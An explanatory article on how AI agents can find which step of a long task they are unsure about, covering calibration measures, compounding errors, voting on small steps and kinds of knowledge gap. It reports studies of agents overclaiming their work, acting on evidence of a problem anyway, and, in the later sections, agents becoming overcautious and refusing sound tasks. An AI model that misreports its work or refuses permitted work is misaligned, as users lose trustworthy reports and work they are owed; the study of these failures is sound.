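# How AI agents can locate their uncertainty in particular steps of a long task

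## Steps, subgoals and confidence: what the problem is

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using tools and reading the results. Its tools may include a web browser, a command line, a company database or an email account. The field has no agreed definition of "agent", according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. But most uses of the term involve a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes what happened and adjusts the plan, repeating until it finishes or needs a person.

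An agent can often do nearly all of a long task but lack one thing it needs. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap. The agent can read, sort and submit receipts, but it does not know the cap, so it pauses and asks whether to fetch the company's expense policy. A knowledge gap is something that part of the task requires and the agent does not yet have, such as the cap in this example. Locating uncertainty means finding such gaps so that the agent does not guess through the whole task or decline all of it.

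A trajectory is the full record of one run: the request, every action and every observation. A step is one action of the agent, such as a tool call or a message, with its stated reason. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a trajectory as a sequence of actions, observations and states of the environment. It divides the state into a log of the interaction, which the agent can read in full, and a database behind the tools, which the agent sees only through the calls it makes. An agent can therefore reason soundly from everything it has read and still be wrong about the database. Its closing message doesn't prove that the task succeeded either. A flight-booking agent may report that it has booked the flight, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists.

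A subgoal is a part of the task with its own result, and it may take several steps. Scoring subgoals reveals ability that pass-or-fail scoring of the whole task misses. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 33 office tasks set in a simulated software company. In three attempts at each task, frontier models fully completed only 7 of them even once, but on 13 they passed at least half of the checkpoints on average. An agent can also bypass a subgoal and still reach the goal, as the web agents in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) occasionally did.

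### A billing correction in six steps

Suppose a company charged customers in one region the wrong tax two years ago and asks an agent to correct the invoices. In a real run, each part of the job would be a subgoal with several tool calls. To keep the arithmetic simple, each part here is a single step with an illustrative chance of being right.

| Step | Work | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
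| 1 | Find the affected invoices | 0.98 |
| 2 | Find the region's past tax rate | 0.60 |
| 3 | Recompute the totals | 0.99 |
| 4 | Test the correction on a copy of the database | 0.99 |
| 5 | Write the correction to the live database | 0.97 |
| 6 | Email the customers | 0.99 |

A step is right if it handles its input correctly. The recomputed totals, for example, are right if they follow from the rate, even when the rate is wrong.

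If the steps are independent and all six must succeed, the task succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.60 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99, which is 0.55. Independence is a simplification; *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors within a run can be correlated. An agent that reports only the 0.55 gives a fair forecast but doesn't show its user what to fix. Six steps at 0.906 each would also give 0.55 and would call for a general review, whereas this job needs only one fact, the correct tax rate. Perfecting the other five steps would raise the task's probability of success only to 0.60, while raising the tax-rate step alone to 0.98 would raise it to 0.90. The average of the six steps is an even worse guide, because at 0.92 it makes the job look in good order.

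Real agents fail in much the same way. Pu and colleagues took tool-use tasks that three leading models could already solve and deleted one piece of information from each request. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every original task at least once in three attempts, but it solved only 60.5% of the altered ones. Giving it a tool for questioning a simulated user raised that figure by 13.2 points. GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 44.7% and regained 23.7 points with the tool. Selection explains some of the drop, because the researchers deliberately chose half of the altered tasks from those that agents had failed in every trial run. Even so, removing one piece of information made the models fail tasks they could otherwise solve, and letting them ask questions recovered only part of the loss.

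A single probability of success doesn't show which part of a task an agent is unsure about. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the chance of success on 100 programming tasks, one of which concerned a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before any work began, an agent put the chance at 45%. Its uncertainty could be located only because it added that the biggest risk was knowing the exact name of a Chromium setting without an outside reference. A later agent, shown the finished patch, found the logic sound and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

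### Guessing, declining and locating the gap

An agent can finish the billing job by guessing. Of 100 runs, about 55 come out right. In about 40, the agent uses the wrong rate, and later steps may not reveal the error. The arithmetic is correct, the test on the copy passes because it uses the same wrong rate, and the agent then overwrites live records and emails the customers.

The agent can also decline the whole task. No customer then gets a wrong correction, but the company doesn't get its list of affected invoices, which the agent would have got right 98 times in 100.

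The remaining policy is to locate the gap and do the rest. The agent finds the invoices, writes the recalculation with the rate left open, and tests it on the copy with a placeholder rate while it looks up the real one or asks the finance department. If the answer raises confidence in that step to 0.98, confidence in the whole task is 0.90. If no answer comes, the agent leaves the live database and the customers alone. It hands over the finished parts with a flag, which is an explicit statement that a particular step is doubtful, assumed, unchecked or undone.

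How much the choice matters depends on how much harm an incorrect run does. If a correct run counts as a gain of 1, guessing beats declining only when an incorrect run counts as a loss of less than about 1.2. Once the agent has looked up the rate and settled it, going ahead beats declining for losses up to about 9.4, provided the lookup itself uses few resources.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or two conflicting records, that makes one of them wrong to carry out. An agent earns the point only if it carries out the sound task and holds back, or asks, on the altered one, so an agent that always acts or always holds back scores zero. Choosing at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents noticed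 the problem too late. They cancelled a flight, found that no suitable replacement existed, and then told the user. A billing agent would make the same mistake if it wrote the new totals, emailed everyone, and only then mentioned that it had assumed the rate.

### Four measures of confidence

To find the gap, the agent or its checker needs a step confidence, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a step is to be right. This number should drop at the tax-rate step and stay high elsewhere. Researchers judge such numbers with a handful of standard measures. Lin and colleagues define these measures for agents, as does Matsnev (2026) in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*.

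An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of cases that turn out right. If it marks 50 steps at 0.8 and 40 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 25 are right, it is overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues found that, on whole tasks, agents built on Gemini 3 Pro gave their finished patches an average 77% chance of working, but 22% worked.

Expected calibration error (ECE) combines such gaps into one number. Each bin holds cases with similar confidence, and its gap is the absolute difference between their mean confidence and the share that were right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. If an agent gets 40 of 50 steps right at 0.9 confidence and 30 of 50 right at 0.6, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05. The result can depend on the number of bins and where their boundaries fall.

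The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the score needs no bins. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right step and 0.81 for a wrong one, so the two steps together have a Brier score of 0.41, the average. An agent gets the best expected score by stating the true probability that each step is right.

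AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right case gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the confidence scores, and 0.5 is chance level. For example, if two right steps have confidence 0.9 and 0.7 and two wrong steps have 0.8 and 0.6, the right step has higher confidence in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

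An agent can be perfectly calibrated without showing which steps are likely to be wrong. Lin and colleagues point out that a constant confidence equal to the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. In 100 runs of the billing job, an average of 552 of the 600 steps, or 92%, are right. An agent that assigns 0.92 to every step has no calibration error, but its confidence scores don't show the user that 40 of the 48 wrong steps concern the tax rate. The table compares this agent with one that states the true chance that each step is right and one that states half that chance.

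| Confidence stated for each step | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 every time | 0 | 0.074 | 0.50 |
| The true chance | 0 | 0.053 | 0.88 |
| Half the true chance | 0.46 | 0.270 | 0.88 |

The agent that halves its numbers is badly calibrated, but it still gives the tax rate its lowest number, so a checker who starts with the lowest number starts in the right place. The same numbers would be a poor guide to whether to write to the live database, because that decision depends on how likely an error is, which a ranking doesn't show. A low number also doesn't show why the agent is unsure. Matsnev argues that a single confidence per step fails to distinguish a difficult action, which calls for care, from an unclear request, which calls for a question.

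### Step, task and account

Papers on agent confidence use the same measures for different questions, and a good answer to one can be a bad answer to another.

A supervisor needs to know whether an agent's step is right before letting it through. In *Critic Experience Bank*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a separate model, called a critic, to estimate before each action the chance that it will advance the task. They argue that task success comes too late, since it is known only after the agent has submitted a form or deleted a file. The chance is hard to estimate because it depends on how the environment will respond. A shell command can be well formed and relevant and still fail because a file or permission is missing.

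*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trains agents to state, at every step, the probability that the whole task will succeed. The argument for this is that long tasks allow many valid routes, so whether a single step is "correct" is often ill-defined, while the outcome of the run is clear. The drawback is that every step is labelled with the outcome of its run. At step 1 of the billing job, the agent should be 0.98 confident in the step but only 0.55 confident in the task. If the run later fails because of the tax rate, a flawless list of invoices is labelled a failure. Such a forecast can help in choosing which tasks to hand over, even though it doesn't point to any step within them. Hathidara's trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task.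 Without such training, even the forecast for the whole task is weak. The estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected before and after the work had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.64.

*Is the agent's account of the step true?* This question is about what has already happened, so a checker can often answer it from the trajectory without knowing whether the work was good. An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, and in 80.4% of those runs its final response claimed a full review or failed to disclose the gap. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked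 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They stress that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately and a successful one inaccurately.

In the billing job, one agent might guess the tax rate, happen to be right, and falsely tell the finance department that it took the figure from the official schedule. Another might fail to find the rate, stop before touching the live database, and report exactly that. A grader who looks only at the corrected invoices would pass the first agent and fail the second.

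## How errors build up over many steps

Suppose each step of a task has the same probability p of going right, regardless of what happened before it, and one wrong step ruins the task. An agent then completes T steps with probability p^T. If p is 0.99, the agent has a 90% chance of completing 10 steps, 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000.

The same formula gives the task length T that an agent can complete with a chosen probability s. Setting p^T = s and taking logarithms gives T × ln(p) = ln(s), so T = ln(s) / ln(p).

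| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing without error is roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate, so halving the error rate doubles that number. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a short test, but it makes the achievable task about ten times as long.

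Real agents break the model's three assumptions, which are that accuracy is constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake.

### Accuracy changes during a run

An agent can fail a long task because it lacks a fact, because its plan is bad or because it slips while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues isolated the slips by giving models both the facts and the plan. Their prompt held a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this experiment, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. Under the constant model, that means an average accuracy of at most 0.955 per turn. The models had almost no trouble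 with lookup alone or addition alone, even over long runs, but they slipped when they had to do both and keep the total.

The researchers counted a turn as right if the model correctly updated its own previous total, even when that total was wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't automatically lower later scores, but accuracy still fell over successive turns. Either the growing text or the model's own mistakes could have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the history with wrong answers inserted at a chosen rate and measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were still nearly perfect when the history was fully correct, but their accuracy dropped as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its earlier ones are in the history.

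Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. For models without such reasoning, deleting all but the most recent turns helped, although that works only when the task doesn't need the older ones. Telling models to recheck their total at each turn gave mixed results, partly because they made new errors while rechecking.

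The evidence from realistic agents is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. Nobody altered the histories of those runs, so the resemblance doesn't establish that self-conditioning caused the failures.

Steps can also become less reliable before the agent has made any mistake. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, built chains of simple arithmetic in which a 24-step task was identical to the first half of a 48-step task. Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more followed. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, lost even more accuracy when its task grew from 48 steps to 96. In both models, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part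 of the loss, although they added only 144 tokens (word fragments) for Qwen3-8B. An agent that passes a step in a short test may therefore be less reliable at the same step in a longer task.

### Why one mistake leads to others

Research on imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's actions, described this problem earlier. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a learner's errors compound because its own actions determine what it sees next. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Its first mistake can lead to a situation the expert never met, which its training didn't cover. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong. In a task of T steps, a first mistake at step t can therefore produce up to T − t + 1 errors, and summing over all steps gives a worst-case expected total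 of about εT²/2.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the bound as T²ε and points to problems where the total loss actually grows with the square of the number of steps. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, a learner whose errors are independent makes 0.1 mistakes on average, while one that never recovers from its first mistake makes 4.9. Doubling the number of steps doubles the first figure and nearly quadruples the second.

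The growth is linear only if mistakes are easy to correct. Ross and colleagues bound the extra cost by uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. To reduce ε, their training method, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in the situations the learner reached, and trains on the answers.

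The bound concerns the number of mistakes in a run, while p^T is the chance of making none. If a single mistake ruins the task, only the first one matters, so the bound adds nothing. The bound is useful for work that can still be used after some mistakes, such as a long report, where the number of bad steps determines how much someone has to redo.

### Recovery, clustered errors and derailment

Recovery is simple to add to the model. If an agent with step accuracy p notices and repairs a share r of its wrong steps before they do harm, its effective error rate is (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent with a step accuracy of 0.99 that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes has an even chance of completing a 693-step task, the same as an agent with an accuracy of 0.999 that repairs none. Without repairs, its chance would fall to even at 69 steps.

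Agents that rely on their own judgement seem to fall far short of that repair rate. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside evidence, and sometimes make it worse. In one comparison it describes, the weakest of three models answered 66% of questions correctly and repaired 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest answered 94% correctly and repaired only 16.7%. This may be because the few errors a strong model still makes lie deeper in its reasoning. At a repair rate of 16.7%, the 69 steps would increase only to 83. Agents repair errors better when they can check their work against something external.

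Errors also cluster, and clustering can help or hurt depending on what is being counted. Take 100 runs of 100 steps with an average step accuracy of 99%, so that 100 steps are wrong in all. If the errors fall independently, about 37 runs are perfect. If instead two runs go off course halfway and get everything wrong from there, the other 98 are perfect. The average step accuracy is the same in both cases, so it can't tell a supervisor whether to expect many small slips or a few disasters. (A later section treats the algebra of correlated steps.)

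Some agents fail in the second way. Chen and colleagues describe Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to the model's context window filling up. Another study in the survey found detectable warning signs in the records of coding agents before they failed, which would not exist if errors were independent. Chen and colleagues conclude that treating errors as independent is "a useful null model", a baseline for spotting departures, and that nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment.

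### Do agents have a half-life?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of that human working time. This constant-hazard model is p^T with minutes in place of steps. Under this model, an agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

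The half-life model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' 80% horizons are a sixth to a quarter of their 50% horizons, which means that agents fail short tasks more often than a half-life implies.

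In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the hypothesis that agents fail at a constant rate. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success at length t is exp(−(t/λ)^k). The failure rate is constant if k is 1, rises if k is larger and falls if k is smaller. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord inferred that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. The choice of curve matters most where users want high reliability. The 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's own curve, and the data aren't enough to determine which curve is right.

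The falling failure rate may come from mixing different tasks, as Ord warned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and half carry 10%. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most runs of the risky tasks have failed, and the average risk among the remaining runs is 2.2%, although no task has become safer. Zhao proves that when tasks differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

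Repeated runs of the same task carry more information. Using those in METR's data, Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task, and found signs that they rise for some of the strongest models. This reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own, which was not true in the arithmetic experiment. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a rival account that doesn't involve steps. It treats the length of a task as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, and fits the data about as well. Like any forecast for a whole task, a time horizon doesn't show where the agent will fail.

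Zhao recommends that benchmarks that already repeat their runs also record whether each run is still correct at a checkpoint fixed in advance, on tasks that share their opening steps. This would take little extra work.

### Voting on very small steps

An agent can complete a very long task despite an ordinary error rate if something corrects its errors at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). The strongest models of the time, working alone, could reliably solve the puzzle only up to five or six disks.

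Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate model call that sees only what it needs for that move. It asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

At p = 0.99, requiring a lead of three votes results in about one wrong decision in a million, which gives a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle. A lead of four reduces the error rate to about one in a hundred million and raises the chance to 99%. MAKER also discards badly formatted answers, because formatting errors can accompany reasoning errors. Relatively small models without extended reasoning were enough for it to complete every move without an error.

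This requires splitting the task. Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting at each turn of their running-total task, but left the model's history in place, and the voting helped little. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) likewise attributes MAKER's success to the combination of splitting the task and cross-checking each piece.

Few real tasks are this well suited to voting at each step. Someone must be able to divide the task into small steps in advance, the system must be able to tell when two answers agree, and the right answer at every step must be more likely than any wrong one. If the right answer has a 45% chance and a single wrong answer has the other 55%, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right one only 35% of the time. Requiring a ten-vote lead reduces that to 12%, so more voting makes the result worse. Voting also can't supply missing knowledge.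 A billing agent that has never seen the old tax rate may return the same plausible guess every time.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that the condition fails on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places on a single row in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the winning strategy and had it make each move in isolation. On the Towers of Hanoi, its error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move, up to 12 disks. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but from n = 12 it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. These moves typically involved a long row of identical pieces, and the model dropped one when it wrote out the new position.

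Pushkin and Abbé call the result a no-recovery bottleneck. A model given only the current position can't detect that it already contains an error, so a single move the model consistently gets wrong ends the attempt. Their remedy, LEAD, first samples several answers for the next move and accepts the answer if all the samples agree. If they differ, the model generates eight-move sequences from both the current position and the previous one, and LEAD chooses the disputed move by a vote among these sequences.

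| Success of o4-mini | n = 11 | n = 12 | n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One isolated answer per move | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Isolated answers with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

The longer view helps because a model may handle a hard move better when it reaches that move from an easier one. GPT-5.2 got the hardest move of one puzzle right in 50% of attempts when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. At n = 13, o4-mini used almost five times as many tokens with this method as with simple voting. The method also misses unanimous wrong answers, because only disagreement triggers the second look. On the largest puzzles, the researchers had to draw 70 answers per move to make disagreement likely enough. However, the hard moves differed between models, so a second model might catch some errors that the first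 makes consistently.

### Which doubtful steps matter

The Checkers Jumping solution at n = 13 has 195 moves, and whether o4-mini succeeds depends on a handful of them. Checking all 195 equally would put most of the effort into moves the model almost never gets wrong. But low confidence in a step isn't enough to choose which steps to check, because the damage from an error also depends on how much later work uses the result. A step with a 20% chance of being wrong spoils 0.2 later steps on average if one later step relies on it, while a step with a 5% chance of being wrong spoils two if 40 later steps rely on it.

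An early error can also affect later steps that don't use its result, if the agent is prone to self-conditioning and the error stays in its context. Checks are therefore best done before the later work begins. In one of Zhao's experiments, Qwen3-8B received the second half of the 48-step chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value. Its failure rate on those steps fell to that of a short task. The restart worked only because the starting value was known to be correct, so to get the same benefit, an agent has to verify a result before building on it. In the billing job, the first result to verify is the doubtful tax rate, because the totals, the live records and the emails all depend on it.

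## Testing each subgoal for missing knowledge

An agent can look for the doubtful part of a task before it starts work, by asking what each subgoal needs and where that will come from. The procedure has five parts:

1. List the subgoals, with what each one needs and what it produces.
2. Mark each needed item as given in the request, obtainable with a tool, remembered from training, or assumed.
3. Test the remembered and assumed items.
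4. Rank the remaining gaps by how much work depends on them and how likely a guess is to be wrong.
5. Repeat the test when an observation changes the plan.

In the billing job, the agent needs the list of affected invoices, the region's old tax rate and a rounding rule to recompute the totals. It can get the invoices with a database query. It may remember a tax rate from training, and it may assume a rounding rule without writing the assumption down.

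A remembered item passes the test if the agent finds a record that confirms it, such as the tax authority's published schedule. For an assumed item, the agent can substitute another plausible value and see whether the result changes. For example, it can calculate the totals by rounding each line and again by rounding each invoice. The assumption is harmless if the totals match, but if they differ, the agent has found a gap in its knowledge.

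For example, an agent could rank gaps in its knowledge by multiplying the chance that its best guess is wrong by the number of steps that use the missing item, directly or through an earlier result.

| Item | Source | Chance that a guess is wrong | Steps that use it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The region's tax rate two years ago | Remembered | 0.40 | 4 | 1.60 |
| Whether the billing or the delivery address decides the region | Assumed | 0.02 | 5 | 0.10 |
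| Whether to round each line or each invoice | Assumed | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 |
| The language of the customer emails | Assumed | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The tax rate ranks far above the rest, so the agent should settle it first. The formula is crude because it gives a test on a copy of the database the same weight as a write to the live one. It also leaves out permission. The agent still needs the finance department's approval for the live write, even if it guesses correctly that the department would give it.

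The list can also grow during the run, as the agent finds gaps that the original plan could not have shown. Suppose the agent looks up the old tax rate and finds that it changed in July of that year. It now has both rates, but it needs to know whether the invoice date or the delivery date decides which one applies.

### Kinds of gap

An agent may lack a fact, but it may also face an ambiguous request, a tool that returns incomplete results, a wrong result from an earlier step, a task its tools can't do, or an action nobody has approved. Researchers have classified these gaps differently, depending on where they looked for them.

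LHAW, a benchmark by Pu and colleagues, has four categories of information that a request can leave out: the goal (what to produce), constraints (limits and methods), inputs (where the data are) and context (background such as company jargon). They derived the categories from what went wrong when office tasks lacked information. Because the categories describe only gaps in the request, they don't cover a tool that breaks halfway through a task.

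*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) starts instead from the next tool call and describes three kinds of gap. In a specification gap, a field that the call requires is missing. In a verification gap, the agent can't confirm the state it relies on or whether its last action worked. In an authority gap, the call would make a commitment or a high-impact change that the user hasn't explicitly approved. In the paper's example, a user writes "give Sarah a bonus", but the payroll tool requires an employee identifier, an amount and a reason. The agent can find the missing details by checking the tool's list of required fields, however confident it is. This makes tool definitions a good starting point for listing what each subgoal needs.

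Liu and colleagues group the eight scenarios in their AgentAbstain benchmark by when an agent could first notice the problem. An agent can notice four of them from the request alone: a missing parameter, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, or a high-stakes action without adequate justification. If it also reads its tool descriptions, it can see that the tools are insufficient. The other three scenarios appear only in the results of tool calls: a necessary tool keeps failing, pieces of evidence conflict, or the agent discovers a new risk. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up a temporary folder, and the agent finds that the files in it are labeled "do not delete". These three scenarios make up 97 of the 263 task pairs (37%), and an agent that tests its plan only before starting can't find the gap in any of those pairs.

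The table shows roughly how the three schemes correspond. A dash means that the scheme has no category for that kind of gap.

| Kind of gap | In the billing job | Liu and colleagues | Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian | Pu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Overwrite the invoices or issue credit notes? | Ambiguous action, conflicting constraints | Specification | Goal, constraint |
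| Unknown fact | The old tax rate | Missing parameter | Specification | Constraint, input, context |
| Unreliable tool | A search returns only some of the invoices | Tool failure | Verification | – |
| Inherited error | Totals rest on a wrong rate | Conflicting evidence | Verification | – |
| Missing ability | No tool can edit a closed invoice | Insufficient tools | – | – |
| Missing permission | Nobody has approved the live write | High-stakes action, emergent risk | Authority | – |

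Inherited errors are the hardest to locate because the later step may look sound. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied them in systems where agents pass work to one another. In 824 execution logs, 36.8% of the errors at these handoffs were corrupted intermediate results that the next agent took as true. Another 29.1% were missing details, and 27.3% were names or references that no longer pointed to the same thing. Only 6.8% came from giving an agent work outside its abilities. The shares may differ for a single agent moving between its own subgoals, but it should still check where an earlier result came from before using it.

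### Which gaps agents notice

AgentAbstain shows how much the kind of gap matters. On average, the 17 models handled both tasks in a pair, one sound and one altered, correctly 67% of the time when the tools were insufficient, but 33% when the request contained conflicting constraints and 28% when evidence conflicted. Lack of skill doesn't explain the low scores, since on the pairs with conflicting constraints, agents completed 90% of the sound tasks but held back on only 41% of the altered ones.

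An agent may never look for evidence of a problem, or it may see the evidence and carry on. To distinguish these cases, Liu and colleagues located the first tool result that revealed the problem in each of the three scenarios that emerge during a run. In 74% of the failures, the agent had received that result and proceeded anyway. In 23%, the evidence never came up, and in 3% the agent acted before it could have seen the evidence.

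A better list of needs could help when the agent never looked for the evidence. The other failures are more common, and to avoid them the agent has to compare each new result with what it has marked as given or assumed. The split between the two kinds of failure also varies by model. GPT-5, its successors, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to find the evidence in at most 3.1% of runs, while the other models failed to find it in 8% to 20%.

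Agents don't seem to become more careful when more is at stake. About half of the AgentAbstain tasks require an action that changes something, such as sending money or deleting a file, and the other half require only a report. Agents correctly held back on 58.5% of the altered tasks in the first group and 61.8% in the second. An agent therefore needs to rank its subgoals explicitly if it is to focus its checks where an error would do the most damage.

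Liu and colleagues also tried an instruction similar to the subgoal test. Before acting, agents had to check that the request was unambiguous, consistent and achievable with their tools, and that no tool result contradicted it. If any check failed, they had to refuse or ask.

| Share of pairs handled correctly | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 62.9% |
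| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 51.2% |

The instruction helped the two models that had rarely held back but made Opus 4.7 too cautious. Opus held back on 92.9% of the altered tasks, up from 79.0%, but carried out only 56.4% of the sound ones, down from 76.1%. The researchers wrote the instruction with all eight scenarios in mind, so it may help less with kinds of gap its author hasn't foreseen.

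Software outside the model can run some of these checks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built a layer that intercepts each tool call and checks it for missing fields, unconfirmed state and missing approval. They tested seven models on 120 scenarios where something required was missing and 24 matched scenarios that supplied the missing item. With only a written safety policy, GPT-4o stopped 83.3% of the hazardous actions but carried out one of the 24 authorised ones. With the software layer, it stopped 90.0% and carried out 22 of the 24. The layer also raised the number of authorised actions Claude Opus 4.6 carried out from two to 19.

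The test is small. The software also checks only that a required field has a value, not whether the agent guessed it, so an agent that guessed a plausible tax rate in the billing job would pass the check.

### Asking about the wrong thing

Noticing that something is missing isn't enough if the agent then asks about the wrong item. LHAW can measure this because its designers know exactly what they removed. A language model first divides a complete request into pieces of information and gives each piece two scores, both 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would suffer if the agent used a wrong value, from a cosmetic difference to outright failure. Guessability is how easily the agent could recover the value without being told. The name of an output file that a grader expects scores 0, an input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 0.5, and an obvious default scores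 1. The priority of a piece is then

criticality × (1 − guessability).

A critical output name has priority 1, and a critical but findable input file has priority 0.5. An agent could use the same formula to rank its own knowledge gaps, but it would have less information than the model that assigns the scores in LHAW, which is given the complete request and sometimes also the record of a successful run.

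In addition to using these scores, Pu and colleagues removed one or two pieces of information from each task and had agents attempt the altered version several times. They classed the missing information as critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded and the outcomes varied, and benign if every attempt reached the same successful result. They also discarded cases where the deletion had produced a new task that made sense by itself. For example, without the age limits, "Find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", and an agent can't tell that anything is missing. The final benchmark has 285 altered tasks.

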